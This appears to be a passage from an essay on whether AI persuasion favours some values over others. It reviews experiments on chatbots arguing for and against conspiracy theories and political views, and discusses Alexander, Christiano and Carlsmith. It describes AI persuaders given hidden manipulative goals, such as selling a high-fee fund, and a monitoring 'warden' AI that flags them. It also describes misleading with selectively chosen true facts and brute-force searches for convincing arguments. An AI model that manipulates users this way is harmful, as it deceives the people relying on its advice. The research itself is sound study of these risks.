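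However, a non-directive AI also moved opinion, by 0.37 points towards "not far enough". Compared with that conversation, arguing for "not far enough" moved opinion a further 0.59 points in the intended direction, and arguing for "too far" moved it 0.75. The apparent advantage of "not far enough" therefore came from discussing feminism with an AI at all, not from that case being easier to argue. The conversation may have prompted people to reflect, or the supposedly neutral AI may have leaned one way. Either could favour one value in practice, although a single topic is weak evidence about values in general.

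An experiment before the 2024 US election also cannot separate how open people are to a view from how well an AI argues for it. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards her, while one supporting Trump moved Harris's supporters just over two points towards him. Trump's supporters may have been easier to persuade, or the case for Harris may have been stronger. The chatbots also argued differently, with right-leaning ones giving more misinformation, according to Science News.

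AI may also be better at weakening views than at strengthening them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment with 1,968 people, found this using GPT-4. In the election experiment, however, chatbots strengthened support among people who already agreed with them. If AI mainly weakens views, it would most hurt values that depend on rarely losing converts.

The importance of facts may create another asymmetry, because a persuader that supplies evidence may do more for values that people defend by pointing to measurable harm than for values based on loyalty or purity. This would add to the argument advantage that Eriksson and Strimling describe, but none of these experiments tested it.

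### Asymmetries that developers create

Developers influence what their models will argue for, and their choices can favour one side even when people are equally open to both. Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against conspiracy theories still reduced belief by 11.0 points, but its arguments for them now raised belief by only 4.6. At these rates, someone using the model to promote a theory would need about 2.4 conversations to offset each conversation an opponent has.

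Part of the difference arose because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often arguing against it instead as it set out the facts. Even when it did make the case, it had only 64% of the standard model's effect. The remaining effect shows the limits of an accuracy rule, because a model can choose true statements that suggest a false conclusion. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", and fact-checkers who look at one claim at a time would have trouble catching it.

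GPT-5.2 showed a stronger asymmetry without any instruction to be accurate. The researchers asked it to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed it to invent evidence, but it promoted the theory in only 21% of those conversations and argued against it in most of the others. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average, so using GPT-5.2 to spread it would have backfired. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each complied with the same request at least 88% of the time.

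This asymmetry, like the one that worried Christiano, leaves one side unable to copy the other's strategy. But it comes from the tool rather than human psychology, so people can escape it by switching to another model. A developer's restriction therefore gives truth a lasting advantage only if equally persuasive models have similar restrictions.

Such restrictions can also affect contests between values. If chatbots arguing for the political right make more false claims than those arguing for the left, an accuracy rule will weaken them more, even though a value isn't wrong just because false claims are made for it. Refusals could restrict more than an accuracy rule does, because a developer could train a model not to argue for a particular moral view, whether or not that view rests on false claims.

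A model's framing can favour a side without any refusal or false statement. UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views* (2025) reports that deliberately biased chatbots often tried to persuade people by reframing the topic. Kalla's result suggests that a hidden lean like this would have little effect over a couple of months. An eight-week experiment can't show whether the effect would add up over years if many widely used models leaned the same way.

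## Whether truth-seeking discussion can cancel the advantage

A bias towards some values, whether in human psychology or in widely used chatbots, would matter less if discussion moved people towards the better view. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that it can in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017). He calls violence a symmetric weapon because it works equally well for whoever uses it. He says the same of rhetoric, since emotional appeals worked for both Martin Luther King and Hitler. He thinks a side relying on symmetric weapons wins only by luck. Logical debate is an asymmetric weapon because it works better for the side that is right, which can offer stronger evidence and more compelling moral principles.

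Alexander sets demanding conditions for this kind of debate. Two people with opposing views must talk directly and willingly, treat each other with respect, and accept that either of them could be wrong. They must agree on the question and stick to it, with no audience keeping score. Even then, debate works slowly and changes few minds at a time. His example of how to do it on a larger scale is a joint study by two teams of researchers who disagreed about whether correcting a misconception makes people hold it more strongly. They designed the study together and found that it generally does not.

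Conversations with AI persuaders meet some of these conditions, since they are private and keep to one topic. But in the experiments, the researchers gave the AI its conclusion in advance, so only the human could change their mind. Costello and colleagues found that AI was about as persuasive when arguing for conspiracy theories as against them. Because the AI's conclusion was fixed, this finding does not refute Alexander, but it does suggest that his conditions matter.

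Alexander compares the mind to a delicate instrument taking readings in a hurricane. One person's reading is poor, but the gusts cancel out if a thousand trustworthy people average theirs. This works if people err independently. If 1,001 people each have a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right 99.9% of the time. But if one view is easier to argue for, it pushes everyone in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove any error this causes because everyone shares it. If that push lowers each person's chance of being right to 45%, the majority is right less than once in a thousand times.

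### How large the truth advantage is

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025), which reports four experiments with 4,607 people. In two, writers tried to persuade others of a claim, and in the other two they tried to attract attention. People wrote the messages in one experiment of each kind, and GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, wrote them in the other. The researchers randomly told writers to use information they believed was true, information they believed was false, or whatever they liked. Readers found the messages meant to be true more persuasive and were more willing to share them.

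Setionago (2026) reports in *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* that false messages often made readers believe the claim less. Writers who were free to choose mostly stuck to the truth, and those who stretched it to attract attention gained nothing.

Whether a message persuaded people depended mainly on how true it seemed, but their willingness to share it depended mostly on positive emotion and on whether the message invited social contact. A pleasant but false message could therefore make up for being less believable by being shared more.

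Fay and colleagues also deliberately left out social media algorithms and bots. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out that false news has spread faster than true news on real platforms, and that corrections don't help people who never see them. According to Setionago, the researchers think platform design may be more to blame than human preference. If so, better platforms could restore truth's advantage, but it may not appear on existing ones.

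*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) criticises a very similar experiment for giving truth a built-in advantage. A writer who has to use information she thinks false cannot choose convenient truths, as a skilled propagandist does. Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025), in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, found that false stories changed opinions no more than accurate but slanted ones. An advantage for truth over outright lies therefore does little against a persuader who can use selected facts instead.

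In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) found a much smaller advantage for truth. They asked 100 students to record two short videos each, one about a real news story and one about a story the student had made up. Viewers, who earned money for guessing correctly, believed 56% of the true videos and 52% of the false ones. If only being believed mattered, a liar could make up this difference by speaking about 8% more often.

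Readers in Fay's experiments could compare a claim with what they already knew, while viewers knew little that could help them judge a stranger's description of an unfamiliar event. This may explain why the results differ. If so, truth's advantage depends on what listeners already know.

The students had expected people to believe 67% of their true videos, and this overconfidence seems to keep people honest. In another experiment, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia paid double for a false video. When students earned the money just for recording it, 81% lied, but when they also had to convince a viewer, only 33% did. Persuaders who measure what works, as AI developers can, may not show the same restraint, because it comes partly from overestimating how often viewers believe the truth.

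### When debate favours the wrong side

In *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), Alexander worried that debate sometimes favours the side that is wrong. On some questions, the easy arguments support the wrong answer and the hard arguments support the right one. People who study such a question learn the easy arguments first, so they move away from the truth and return only if they reach the hard ones. He calls these questions epistemic traps. Escaping one may require arguments that no one has found yet.

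Alexander's main historical example is British socialism around 1900. Intellectuals could easily find arguments for central planning, but the first good arguments against it, from the economists Hayek and Mises, came 25 years later. Many ordinary people opposed communism out of loyalty to king, country or God. Alexander thinks they were right, though he admits this may have been a coincidence. Readers who disagree with him about communism will need a different example.

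He sees the same problem in his work as a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist can easily argue autistic patients into agreeing that their repetitive movements do them no good, because most cannot explain why they move this way. Patients who lose this argument end up unhappier and avoid the psychiatrist.

The moral argument theory makes this worry more serious. A custom that people can defend only by appealing to tradition or authority has an argument disadvantage, even if it prevents harm in a way nobody has worked out. Opinion would then drift away from the custom just as it drifts away from a prejudice.

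Alexander argues that customs survive because they are good at spreading, which is no evidence that they are ethical, and that questioning tradition is itself a tradition, five centuries old and very successful. He therefore does not conclude that people should keep their traditions. He recommends trying to understand a custom before dropping it, testing changes on a small scale, and leaving unpopular opinions alone for a while in case their holders find better arguments. Leaving them alone would help sound views that are hard to put into words, but it would also give unsound views more time.

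A simpler objection, which LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* credits to Davis Kingsley, is that an asymmetric weapon need not favour your side. Shouting matches favour the loud, advertising favours the rich and long debates favour people with time to spare, so everyone has a reason to push for the kind of dispute that suits them. People who demand calm, logical debate may sincerely want the truth, but they also tend to be good at it.

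### From facts to values

Even if truth has an advantage on questions of fact, that advantage would protect values only where they depend on facts. One parent may approve of smacking because she thinks it improves children's behaviour, and good evidence that it doesn't could change her mind. Another may approve because he thinks parents have the right to punish as they see fit, and no finding about behaviour bears on that belief.

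The conversion model gives a sense of how much this limits the protection. In the earlier illustration, value A gains 0.05 a year in log odds. Suppose now that A's appeal depends partly on a false belief, and that conversations about this belief favour the other side by an extra 0.10. If a share f of all conversations concern the belief, A gains

0.05 − 0.10 × f

a year. Truth stops A only if at least half of all conversations are about the facts. If a fifth are, A still grows from 1% of the population to half, but takes about 153 years instead of 92.

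The philosopher Robert Fogelin doubted that argument can settle the remaining disagreements. According to Aikin and Talisse's *Deep Disagreements*, he thought argument succeeds only between people who share a background of beliefs, values and ways of resolving questions. It therefore cannot resolve deep disagreements, where this background is missing.

Most disputes about values are probably not fundamental, since liberals and conservatives both respond to arguments about harm and fairness. But these shared concerns help whichever side can appeal to them. Whether that side is right depends on whether widely accepted reasons are good ones.

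The liberal drift of moral opinion is a test case. A moral realist, who thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can call it progress. On this view, people accept arguments about harm and fairness because harm and unfairness really are wrong, and opinion moves as they work out the consequences. A sceptic says the drift shows only which arguments persuade most listeners. If everyone cared about purity and only some people cared about fairness, opinion would drift the other way, and people would call that progress too.

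Polls cannot settle this, because both accounts predict the same shift in opinion. The realist needs some independent reason to trust the widely accepted arguments. Agreement among people who otherwise differ is some evidence, as it is with witnesses, but people may agree about harm and fairness only because they share an evolutionary history. The sceptic, who thinks moral change only ever reflects which values spread more easily, must accept that people discovered nothing when they rejected slavery. She can still welcome the change because it fits her values, but people with other values can regret it on the same grounds.

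Asking people whether they are glad they changed their minds does not help either, because converts usually approve of their new values, however they acquired them.

Christiano avoids part of this dispute by judging the process that changes his values instead of the result. He is content for the kinds of argument he endorses to change his values, but he does not endorse being converted by someone who searched by brute force for whatever argument would work on him. This position requires only that people can tell which ways of changing their minds they approve of on reflection, so it doesn't depend on there being moral truths.

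An example with invented numbers shows why the search matters. Suppose a randomly chosen argument has a 10% chance of convincing you of a view you would endorse after careful thought, and a 0.1% chance of convincing you of one you would not. A persuader tests arguments on an accurate simulation of you and presents one that works, if there is one. Assume each argument's success is independent of the others'.

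| Arguments tested | Chance of finding one that works, for a view you would endorse | The same, for a view you would not endorse | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 65 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 10% | 11 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.0 |

If a single argument convinces you, that is good evidence that you would endorse the view, but it is no evidence if someone searched through 10,000 arguments to find one that would convince you. A lawyer who tries out ten arguments on a colleague does little damage, so Christiano's distinction can be a matter of degree and still be useful.

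The table also shows how greater persuasive power, equally available to everyone, can erode truth's advantage. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* describes two possible futures. If truth's advantage grows as persuaders improve, better AI could raise the standard of debate by finding the best case for sound but unintuitive views. If the advantage is weak or absent, people will be able to find persuasive arguments for any position. An extreme search for persuasive arguments would also cancel the advantage that simple values have over subtle ones, but only by making it possible to persuade anyone of any view.

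### Remedies and their costs

The most direct defence is to limit contact. In the conversion model, if the two camps talk to each other half as often, value A takes 184 years to reach half the population instead of 92. Value A still spreads unless contact stops entirely.

Christiano considers complete separation in *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021). Two people, Alice and Bob, could think about their values apart, perhaps for a very long time, and then meet again. They would lose whatever they might have learned from each other, along with the contact that helps keep people sane. Meeting again would also be risky, because either of them might have decided in the meantime to manipulate the other.

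A less drastic option is an AI that watches for manipulation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make four decisions each, such as which job candidate to hire or which fund to invest in, while chatting with an AI. In two of the conversations the AI had a hidden goal, for example to sell a fund with high fees. Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and privately warned them when it suspected manipulation. The manipulator succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden helped least in the hiring task, where the improvement was not statistically significant.

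The warden was a weaker model than the manipulator. In simulations where AI models played the users, successful manipulation fell from 34.7% to 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the user, and to 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. People could therefore get much of the protection without using the most advanced AI.

Wardens also interfere with honest advice. Honest AIs succeeded 8.6 percentage points less often when a warden was present, and 14.8 points less often in the main simulations. In the investment task, the warden encouraged some users' wish to avoid the worst case and treated honest advice about maximising returns as possible manipulation. How much risk to accept is partly a question of values, so the warden was itself biasing the decision. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a warden could be more suspicious of some value systems than of others. Participants rated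 their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, so such a bias would be quite influential. The decisions in the experiment also had a better and a worse option, which a warden could use to spot bad advice, but disputes about values often lack such a check.

Christiano's own proposal in *Decoupling deliberation from competition* is more ambitious. Alice and Bob would each have an aligned AI that earned money, kept its owner safe and, if necessary, fought for them. Meanwhile, Alice and Bob could work out what they wanted at their own pace, then tell the AIs how to use the influence the AIs had gathered. Because the AIs would handle the competition, nobody would have to adopt a value because it helped them compete.

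Christiano cannot fit persuasion into this scheme because it belongs to both activities. Alice and Bob need to talk in order to learn from each other and settle their differences, but every conversation also gives each of them a chance to filter the facts or play on the other's fears, and a reason to race to become smarter before they are ready. He suggests early agreements not to race or manipulate, but expects the result to be messy. Any such rule will also hurt someone, such as people with money to spend if advertising is limited, or people whose views sound best when shouted if shouting is limited. Those people have a reason to use their advantage while they can.

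Even if the separation works, it has a drawback. Under competition, communities that reason badly tend to lose out to communities with more accurate views. Without that pressure, a community could devote vast resources to something that nobody would want after clearer thought. One commenter on the essay contrasted a rosy view, on which competition weeds out a few failures, with a pessimistic one, on which almost everyone would go astray without it. The commenter saw little evidence for the widespread, permanent backsliding that the pessimistic view predicts.

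The last remedy is for a majority to stop a minority instead of copying it. To stop value A from spreading in the first illustration, the majority would have to silence more than 60% of what A-holders say. It would also have to judge A by the values that A-holders were challenging. In the eighteenth century, such a majority might have silenced the opponents of slavery.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks at this kind of trade-off in *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk. Even if engineers solve alignment, so that AIs faithfully pursue whatever values people give them, good values could still lose because their content may be a handicap. People who refuse to lie, or who stop to think about whether a plan is right, may fall behind rivals who do neither. Carlsmith lists uneven persuasion among these handicaps. His main example is "locusts", imagined agents that want only to grow and consume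 resources as fast as possible.

Carlsmith separates such cases from arms races, in which every side would prefer smaller arsenals but struggles to coordinate. Locusts have no interest in a truce because they want the waste itself. People whose values spread easily are in a similar position, since they would lose converts under a truce on persuasion. The remaining option is to prevent the favoured values from arising or growing, which he finds frightening because it could bring tyranny or stagnation. He still thinks the best futures would probably need a good deal of this prevention, at least against locusts. The case for it is weaker when values are merely persuasive, because the people who adopt them may have been right to change their minds.

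One commenter on the talk was more hopeful, putting the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at about 80%. On that estimate, even unrestrained competition with locusts would lose only about a fifth of the future's value. This is less reassuring about persuasion, because converts bring their resources with them and defending a border doesn't prevent that.

A truce may still be possible if the parties agree to it early. Christiano points out that Alice and Bob would find it easier to promise each other respect while neither knows who will end up more powerful. Similarly, two camps that did not know whose values spread more easily could both gain from banning brute-force searches for arguments. But that ignorance may not last, because Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson have already published forecasts for 102 moral opinions, which each side can use to see where it can expect to win.
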